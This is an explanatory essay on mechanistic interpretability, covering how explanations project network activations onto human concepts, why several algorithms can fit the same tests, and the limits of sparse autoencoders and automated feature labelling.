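# Mechanistic interpretability as a projection onto human concepts, and the risk of attributing a model's behaviour to the wrong algorithm

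## The argument and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. The field exists because nobody designs those computations. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the network's numbers (billions of them in a large language model) until the outputs are good. Researchers can read every number and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

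Explanations in this field usually translate a network's internal numbers into concepts that people already have, such as "positive sentiment" or "the subject of the sentence". The translation is approximate because it leaves out whatever those concepts cannot express. As a result, the explanation may describe a sensible procedure that a programmer might have written, while the network does something less intuitive that gives the same answers on the inputs researchers happened to test.

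### Layers, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which applies simple mathematical operations to the numbers it receives from the layer before. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token position, and this vector is called an activation. The network's parameters are the fixed numbers that determine how one activation turns into the next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares having all the parameters and activations to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which would provide a wealth of data but still no explanation.

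Explanations need larger units than single numbers, and researchers call these units features. A feature is a property or variable that researchers take a network to represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature of the activations, which helps to describe the activation vectors statistically, also differs from a feature of the model, which later layers use in their computation.

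A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers credit with carrying out one task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define it purely by structure, as any part of the network's wiring diagram that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. To test whether a circuit performs the task, they run it alone and count how often its output differs from that of the full network.

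A readout is any human-readable output that a method computes from activations, such as a list of labelled features or a sentence. One can think of it as a projection of activations onto what a chosen vocabulary can express. In geometry, projecting the vector (3, 4, 5) onto the plane of its first two coordinates gives (3, 4, 0), and so does projecting (3, 4, −9). Some interpretability methods are projections in this exact sense and others only figuratively, but in both cases different activations can give the same readout. Let *r*(*h*) be the readout of an activation *h*, and *g*(*h*) the output that the rest of the network computes from it. If two activations have the same *r* but different *g*, no account based on the readout alone can predict both outputs.

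### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A description of a model's behaviour covers its inputs and outputs, and a mechanistic explanation adds a claim about the steps in between. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore separate two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of data, to the extent that its intermediate states match the model's activations layer by layer. The standards differ because programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. For example, one program sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items until everything is in order, while another splits the list and merges the sorted halves, and nobody could tell from the sorted lists which program produced them.

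The attributed algorithm is the procedure that researchers say the model follows. The model's own mechanism is the computation that the network performs, whether or not anyone can describe it. People want to know the mechanism, and not just have a table of outputs, largely because it should let them predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. The tested distribution is the range of inputs on which researchers found and checked an explanation.

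An explanation of a model's behaviour can fit every input tested and still be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On a collection of fishing photographs, the explanation "it recognises the shape of a fish" would match all of the classifier's outputs. A photograph of a fish in open water, with no fingers in view, could show that the explanation is wrong.

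A network may have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, even when we refer to the model's own mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue for this by pointing to biology, where the same phenomenon can be explained in terms of organs, cells or molecules without contradiction. The worry is about accounts that get the causal steps wrong at the level they describe.

### Four steps

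No single text contains the whole argument. The version below combines parts from different authors, several of whom were making other points at the time.

1. A readout keeps only what its vocabulary can express.
2. Several algorithms fit the same measurements.
3. People prefer the algorithm that makes sense to them, and report that one.
4. So the attributed algorithm may agree with the model only on the tested distribution.

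Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the point about vocabulary most clearly in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and that even an apparently shared one, such as sentiment, would differ on close inspection. They therefore propose new words for machine concepts. They also concede that a long enough description in existing words may capture any concept, though it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with others. If so, the limit is practical. Short labels lose much of a concept's meaning, some of which a paragraph might keep.

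Méloux and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment supporting the claim that several algorithms can fit the same network. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and enumerated its possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average as a combination of logic gates. They also started from two different candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network's internal states perfectly, even under intervention. But XOR has only four possible inputs, ignoring some added noise, so all of these explanations agree about every output. The result therefore supports the claim but doesn't show how often rival explanations would disagree on new inputs.

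The evidence from language models is less settled. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 defensible combinations of settings for analysing how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Of these, 7,561 yielded a claim about the circuit, and 73% of pairs of claims conflicted. The most common claim placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in late ones. Part of the disagreement was about circuit size, but 27% of pairs still conflicted when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and only the layers they pointed to. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were functionally interchangeable, which would make much of the disagreement harmless. Mahale tested for interchangeability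 and found almost no functional agreement between circuits. The studies used different models and methods, so neither result refutes the other.

The claim about human preference is widely held but has the least evidence. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may "project their human understanding onto models" that use unfamiliar concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give nearly the same warning about "alien" structure, and Hewitt and colleagues list confirmation bias among the field's recurring problems. Méloux and colleagues connect the expectation of a single explanation to psychological work on people's preference for coherent stories and definite conclusions. This evidence is mostly general psychology and doesn't measure how often interpretability researchers, faced with two equally good explanations, choose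 the more human-looking one.

Even a strong preference would do little harm if networks tended to learn algorithms that people find natural. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a version of this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that the algorithms of networks that generalise are understandable to humans. They regard it as a precondition for the field's success. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that the existence of such human-graspable processes is "just that: an assumption". Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether this conjecture holds. An algorithm can be understandable without being the first one a person would guess, so researchers could still guess wrong even if the conjecture is true.

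*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and Chen, 2024) gives an early form of the conclusion about untested inputs. It shows that a simplified version of a model can match the original on its training data but fail to match it on other data. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the same concern about interpretable stand-ins for parts of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish, comes closest to joining the steps of the argument. It argues that when several explanations fit the observed data equally well, their claims can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. How often they do is an empirical question.

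### An example with brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand, using strings of opening and closing brackets. Rule A accepts a string if it is properly nested, so that every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one. Rule B accepts a string if it has the same number of opening and closing brackets.

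One can implement both rules with a running count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. Rule B accepts if the count ends at zero. Rule A accepts if the count ends at zero and never falls below zero on the way. There are 16 strings of length four. Both rules accept (()) and(), and both reject the ten strings with unequal numbers of brackets. They disagree on the remaining four:

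| String | Running count | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | reject | accept |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | reject | accept |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | reject | accept |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | reject | accept |

The rules give the same answers on any test set that omits these four strings. Looking inside the network while using such a test set can also mislead. Suppose the network follows rule A, and a researcher disables the part that checks for a negative count. The network's answers on the other 12 strings don't change, because every string that should fail already fails on its final count. The researcher could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the check does nothing.

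The main problem is data that systematically exclude the strings on which the rules give different answers, rather than small samples. Ten strings drawn at random from the 16, with repeats allowed, miss all four such strings only about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded such strings from training. Their 270 networks were all nearly perfect on strings of the training kind but followed different rules on the rest. Ordinary data can exclude such strings by accident. Published code, for instance, rarely contains a closing bracket with nothing to close.

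Other rules besides A and B also fit the test set. With the answers on the 12 strings fixed, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the other four. Rule A rejects all four and rule B accepts all four, which leaves 14 other rules that hardly anyone would propose. One of these accepts `())(` and rejects the other three. A network follows this rule if, on unfamiliar strings, it only checks whether the first bracket is an opening one, and some of the networks in the experiment behaved that way.

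### Three ways to go wrong

People who raise this worry often conflate three failures that can occur separately: losing information, choosing variables the model does not use, and naming the wrong algorithm.

Suppose again that the network follows rule A, and that the readout has a label for the final count but none for "the count has been negative". The resulting explanation is rule B. Everything in it is true of the network, but it is incomplete. Any explanation short enough to understand must leave something out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compression as part of understanding, so losing information is not in itself a defect. It becomes a problem when a reader assumes the explanation is complete, or when nobody has measured how much the model's outputs depend on what was left out.

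Choosing variables the model does not use is nearly the opposite mistake. Suppose the network follows rule B, and a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, to detect proper nesting. On the 12 strings where the rules agree, "properly nested" and "equal numbers" apply to the same strings. A probe that detects only equality therefore scores perfectly as a nesting detector, although the network never computes nesting. Joshi and colleagues list this difference between what one can decode and what the model uses as one of several gaps between evidence and claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame the field's unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, and the figure would be lower under a looser reading of verbs like "encodes".

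An explanation can also identify the right variables but the wrong algorithm. Both rules use the running count, so a researcher might find the count in a network that follows rule B, show by intervention that the output depends on it, and wrongly report that the network checks nesting. The network's outputs would reveal the mistake only on the four excluded strings.

Some wrong algorithms produce the same outputs as the right one. For example, repeatedly deleting adjacent pairs `()` and accepting if nothing is left gives the same verdicts as rule A on every string of any length. Someone who attributed this procedure to a network that counts would always predict its answers correctly, but would go wrong when trying to edit the network, because it has no deletion step. The explanation lacks what Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness, which means reaching the right outputs by the same mechanism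 as the model. This matters to someone who wants to repair the network, but not to someone who only needs to predict whether it will accept or reject a string.

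## What a sparse dictionary keeps and discards

In the bracket example, a researcher could guess which variables to look for because there are only a few sensible ways to check brackets. Nobody can list the variables a language model might use. Its individual neurons can't serve as the variables either, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network to find candidate variables. They usually choose a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and others have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4.

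### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Let *h* be an activation of *n* numbers, and let the dictionary have *m* entries, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Each entry is a latent. An SAE has two parts:

encoder: *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

decoder: *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The encoder computes one number for each latent. The matrix *W*ₑ and the vector *b*ₑ come from training, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. A latent is active on an input if its number is above zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction (a column of *W*_d) and adds everything up, which gives the reconstruction *ĥ*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss as

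loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ*S*(*z*)

with an extra term in some designs to revive latents that never activate.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it favours dictionaries from which the activation can be rebuilt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse codes unrelated to the activation. The second term favours using few latents at a time. *S* is typically the sum of the latents' values or the number of active latents, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction.

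Reconstruction alone would not make a dictionary readable. A large enough dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly by devoting entries to each raw coordinate of *h*, but those entries would only reproduce the original neurons. The choice between dictionaries therefore depends mostly on the preference for sparsity. Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term depends on how later layers use *h*, so the loss would be the same even if they ignored it. Most of the problems below follow from this.

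Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one of its layers. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents, with about 35 to 44 active on a typical input.

### What each encoder can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the step σ is a geometric projection, or close to one, for the common designs. It moves the *m* numbers the encoder has computed to the nearest point of an allowed set. For a ReLU (rectified linear unit) encoder, this set contains every vector without negative entries. A TopK encoder also allows at most *k* nonzero entries. A JumpReLU encoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, which combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. Suppose the four numbers are (3, 1, −2, 2.5). ReLU gives (3, 1, 0, 2.5), JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 gives (3, 0, 0,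 2.5), and TopK with *k* = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0).

The complete map from *h* to *ĥ* is a projection only in a looser sense. Applying a true projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, and the SAE's loss doesn't enforce this. But the reconstruction can only combine a few dictionary directions, so it loses any part of *h* that such a combination can't represent.

The choice of σ also determines where in activation space a latent can be active, and therefore which concepts a single latent can isolate.

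| Encoder | A latent is active when | Implied assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | *h* is on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | *h* is on one side of a flat boundary, shifted by the threshold | The same as for ReLU |
| TopK | its value is among the *k* largest | Each concept has its own range of directions, and all concepts have the same number of dimensions |

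Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial data built to violate them. In the first test, clusters of points in a plane represented concepts, and no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on clusters that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on the others. TopK latents could be active over more flexibly shaped regions but did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster.

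The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions of internal variation. A TopK encoder must use the same number of latents, *k*, for every input, and it captured 80% of a cluster's variance only once *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures distances to learned reference points, and it did well on both tests. They don't present it as the best design for every purpose, because it makes its own assumption, that concepts lie far apart. They also saw signs of uneven separability in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and in an image model, but nobody knows what share of the concepts in a large language model have awkward shapes.

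Earlier work cited by Hindupur and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. An SAE could reproduce these seven points perfectly with seven latents, one for each day. The readout would then be a single word such as "Friday", without the circular arrangement. If the network works out "three days after Friday" by moving the point three sevenths of the way round the circle, someone who sees only seven separate labels would more naturally propose a lookup table. Examining the latents as a group can recover the circle, and researchers have found a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together trace out a cycle. Inspecting the latents one at a time would not have revealed it.

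### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and a remainder, *h* = *ĥ* + *ε*. Researchers can drop *ε* and run the rest of the network on *ĥ*, but then they are studying a damaged model. They can instead add *ε* back as a single uninterpreted term, which preserves the model's output but leaves the explanation incomplete.

The standard measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance explained:

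FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation, so a dictionary that scores 0 does no better than always guessing the mean. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2. They scored from 0.83 to 0.90, which means they missed 10% to 17% of the variance. Larger dictionaries miss less, but the improvement is small relative to the increase in size. In the experiments by Leask and colleagues, making the dictionary 128 times larger reduced the average squared error by 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14.

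Some of what a sparse dictionary discards is meaningful. Leask and colleagues found that their SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". Their SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar, and a reader of its output would have had no sign that the phrase was missing. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 over its usual level, about twice the rise in the larger one. In total, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing some information altogether, not just representing it coarsely.

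Another common score, loss recovered, can make the damage look smaller than it is. Researchers replace *h* with *ĥ*, let the network continue, and measure how well it predicts the next token. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as the original, and 0 means it predicts as badly as when the whole activation is set to zero. Zeroing an activation partway through a network ruins its predictions, so an SAE can do substantial damage and still score high. If the prediction loss is 2 for the original, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros, the score is 10/11, or about 0.91. Yet a model with a loss of 3 is far weaker than one with a loss of 2. Another way to measure the damage is to estimate how much training compute a model of equal quality would need. With OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

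Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, one equal to 10 or −10 and the other equal to 1 or −1. A reconstruction that keeps only the first explains about 99% of the variance. But if the next layer uses only the second, the reconstruction has discarded all the information that layer uses.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

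An SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly and still give a misleading list of the model's variables. The SAE loss rewards features that describe the activations, whether or not later layers use them. Interpretability researchers have worked out four simple cases in which the features of the activations differ from the features the model uses.

In the first case, the structure comes from the data. Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and computes something from each without using any relationship between them. If every data point happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on a transformed version of that curve. A researcher would find this transformed curve and might think it important, although no step in the network depends on it.

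Networks with random parameters can test this worry because they have learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2, and automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score highly at predicting when those latents would be active. Any sensible pattern behind those scores came from the text or from how a random network happens to transform it. Unlike the trained network's latents, however, the random network's latents mostly failed to reappear when the SAE training was repeated. Repeating the training can therefore detect this particular failure, which readable descriptions alone would not reveal.

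In the second case, the SAE and the model divide the same curve differently. Suppose activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might cut it into 500 short segments, while the model's later layers use 100 directions that divide most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches very finely. The activations alone don't show which stretches are crucial, because that depends on how the later layers use them.

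The third case concerns variables that combine, such as colour and shape, and deserves a closer look below.

The fourth comes from how networks approximate functions. A layer of ten neurons can approximate *x*² with a weighted sum of ten bent lines. The next layer receives only that sum, so one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters and the other nine are by-products. An SAE has no information about which direction the next layer uses. Different neurons are active for *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so an SAE could assign different latents to "positive input" and "negative input", even though the next layer receives approximately 4 both times. In this small network, the important direction is easy to find from the output weights. It would be much harder to find in a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, with each neuron taking part in many of them. The by-products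 could look meaningful there, since each would be active only when its function was in use.

### Colour and shape

Suppose a model's activations represent four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can describe these objects using one latent for each property (blue, red, square, circle) or one for each object.

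Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. Each object activates two latents if the dictionary has a latent for each property, but only one if it has a latent for each object. If the penalty counts active latents, it is lower for the second dictionary, so the SAE learns a composite latent for each object.

A penalty on the sum of the latents' values gives the same ranking. If the four property directions are at right angles and have length 1, a blue square is the sum of two of them and has length √2. Dictionary directions also have length 1 (otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening them), so the composite latent takes the value √2 ≈ 1.41, while the values of the two property latents add up to 2. Changing λ doesn't change the ranking, because both dictionaries reconstruct equally well and any positive λ therefore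 favours the composites.

A small dictionary can instead favour property latents. Two colours and two shapes need four latents under either scheme, but ten colours and ten shapes need 20 property latents or 100 composites, and a small dictionary may not have room for the composites. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE learns six latents and a larger one learns nine. Researchers have good reason to use larger dictionaries because they reconstruct better, but larger dictionaries also have room for composites.

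The composites can fail on new inputs. Suppose the data never included a red circle, so the SAE learned only "blue square", "red square" and "blue circle". The model still handles a red circle correctly because it reads colour and shape separately. But the SAE can only add non-negative amounts of its three directions, so its best reconstruction is half of "red square" plus half of "blue circle", which leaves half of the activation's squared length unexplained. An account based on the three latents would fit every object in the data but misdescribe a red circle.

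Leask and colleagues found evidence that real SAEs form composites. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 entries. The meta-SAE decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs similar in size to the meta-SAE.

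The decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the latent directions. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with "scientist" and "Germany" separately. A meta-SAE has the same kind of loss as an SAE and no more access to what later layers do, so it shows that the dictionary entries can be divided, but not which division, if any, the model uses.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A researcher would need to examine how the network uses them, or find an input where only one is present.

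### A model that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online discussion between interpretability researchers extends the colour and shape problem to a network that draws animals on request. The network's first thirty layers process the request and set roughly fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these variables into a picture using purely geometric procedures.

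If a researcher trained an SAE on the activations in the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, it would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and in a larger dictionary perhaps "fat giraffe". This is because each request involves one animal, so the sparsest description has one latent for each kind. The researcher would see the "giraffe" latent activate whenever the network drew a giraffe, and might conclude that the network recalls what giraffes look like and draws from memory, which would be consistent with every request in the data.

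But nothing in the second half of the network is specific to giraffes. If someone sets the fifty variables to suit a unicorn, it will draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. The account based on memory doesn't predict this. It makes the network look like a catalogue of animals when the network is a more general drawing procedure, so anyone relying on that account would underestimate what the network can do.

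One objection is that a language model, unlike this network, doesn't do the same thing on every input. It performs a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so there is real sparsity for an SAE to find. The SAE's dictionary also has to cover all those tasks, and a thousand entries used for individual animals leave a thousand fewer for Latin grammar or computer code, so the SAE might learn the fifty attributes after all. This objection seems right, but it means the outcome depends on the size of the dictionary relative to the variety of tasks. The Einstein result suggests that at least some dictionaries are already large enough to contain composites.

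The story is harder to answer when both descriptions are correct. Suppose one part of a language model looks up facts about elephants by reading an "elephant" direction, and another part reads "furriness" to work out whether someone with allergies might have a problem. The thousand animal directions lie within the fifty-dimensional space of attributes, so the activation can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes. Adding the two sums gives twice the activation. A dictionary that contains both sets of directions must therefore split the activation between them, and its latents will no longer have the values that either part of the model reads.

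Some researchers reply that an "elephant" direction made up entirely of attributes is just a common combination, not a separate variable. But part of the model does read that particular combination, and describing how that part works only in terms of attributes would make it look very complicated. If models contain many cases like this, no single dictionary for a layer could list all the variables that later layers use.

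### The same activations, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a model's own variables, independent training runs should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial values of their parameters. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

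Gerasimov and colleagues studied this in more detail with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any latent in that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is a closer match than it sounds, because random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

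The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable latents from different runs also occupied roughly the same region of activation space, as one would expect if each run captured the same plane but with its axes at a different angle. In a simulation with 100 known directions, 20 of them confined to a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

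Much of the instability is therefore in the choice of variables rather than in the information captured. This matters less to someone who wants to know whether a layer contains certain information than to someone who wants to name the steps of an algorithm, because two runs could lead them to name the same activity differently.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. For one TopK-type design on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the share of closely matching latents was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. ReLU SAEs did better, going from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score gives little assurance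 that more data wouldn't change the latents. Some of the best available matches were poor, including one that paired a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

The choice of data also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random, this usually made the latents easier to describe automatically but the reconstructions worse. A researcher who chooses the dictionary whose latents are easiest to describe may therefore get one that reconstructs activations less accurately.

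The latents a dictionary contains also depend on its size. As a dictionary grows, some latents split into narrower ones. In one early case, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues found that some other latents in larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from smaller dictionaries, as composites would, and that others were new. They conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, though they tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

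Better training can reduce the dependence on seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of this dependence to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and reports much better agreement between runs for ReLU and TopK designs after a change that aligns the two. However, stability can come with less accurate reconstruction. In the GPT-2 comparison, a ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but its FVE was 0.83, against 0.89 for a TopK design with similar sparsity. Stability also doesn't show that the features belong to the model. In the colour and shape example, every run would learn the same four composites, so their perfect agreement would be misleading.

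### Several levels of description

Many researchers accept these results and still think SAEs are useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Some conclusions may also survive a change of dictionary. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. Matched directions from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained.

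A more principled defence of composite latents is that any description of a model in terms such as "red" or "square" is a translation, and a translation can be correct at more than one level. If a later layer responds to red, adding up the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents gives the same answer as using a single "red" latent. On this view, composite latents are inconvenient, but the serious failure would be missing a concept completely.

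The defence works for the objects in the data, but not for the red circle, which never appeared there and has no latent whose effect one could add. The same defence would also justify using raw neurons, which carry all the information and whose effects one could in principle add up in the same way. Researchers turned to SAEs because explanations in terms of neurons are too complicated to follow, so it matters whether the new variables simplify the model's steps or just rename its inputs.

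Later computation can often show which level the model uses. If the next layers respond identically to a blue square and a blue circle, they are using colour. Several methods use this kind of information to find features. Some train SAEs to preserve the network's final output as well as the activation, transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and other methods decompose the network's parameters directly. Critics of ordinary SAEs think this concedes their main point, because the features then come from the computation and not from the activations alone. Defenders could reasonably answer that an SAE gives a first draft of the features, which researchers can correct by examining later layers. That correction still requires the right inputs. If researchers have no red circle to test, they can't tell whether a model uses colour and shape or has memorised three objects.

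## Attaching human labels to features

A newly trained SAE is a list of numbered directions without names. Before researchers can use a latent in an explanation, they need to know what it stands for. An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand latents, so they usually have a language model write a short description, or label, for each one. The label brings human concepts into the explanation, and it can be wrong even if the dictionary is perfect.

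### From activations to a label

OpenAI researchers introduced the standard labelling procedure in 2023 to describe individual neurons, and others soon applied it to SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version with three stages.

They first run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they then show a second language model (the explainer) 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a concise description of what the passages have in common. One latent was active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label mentioned movement or change, "often indicating a return". Finally, another model (the scorer) receives the label and a set of passages, and has to predict where the latent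 is active. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, which researchers measure in several ways:

| Score | What the scorer has to do |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is at every token |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the latent |

Detection and fuzzing require passages on which the latent is inactive, and researchers often pick these at random, which makes it easy for an overly broad label to score well. Suppose a latent responds only to cellos but is labelled "classical music". If one of 50 random passages is about classical music without a cello, the scorer classifies all 50 activating passages and 49 of the 50 inactive ones correctly, an accuracy of 99%. If all 50 inactive passages were about classical piano or violin music, the scorer would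 get them all wrong, and its accuracy would drop to 50%.

### Strong activations and a single corpus

Many explainers are given only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activations. Labels based on the strongest passages were more specific and better at ruling out unrelated text, but they often failed on weaker activations. Wider sampling produced some labels that were too vague to mean much. A researcher who also scores labels on only the strongest passages will not notice that they fail on weaker ones.

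The choice of texts can matter even more than the choice of activation strengths. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, several of the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, some of the top ones described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone using only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

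This neuron was not unusual, since the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten top-activating sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Both found a pattern in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

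Much of this is explained by how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. It places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood changes with the dataset. The pattern can therefore be real and easy to see even if the network doesn't use that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't conclude that every pattern is an illusion, because they found some directions along which particular words became steadily more common.

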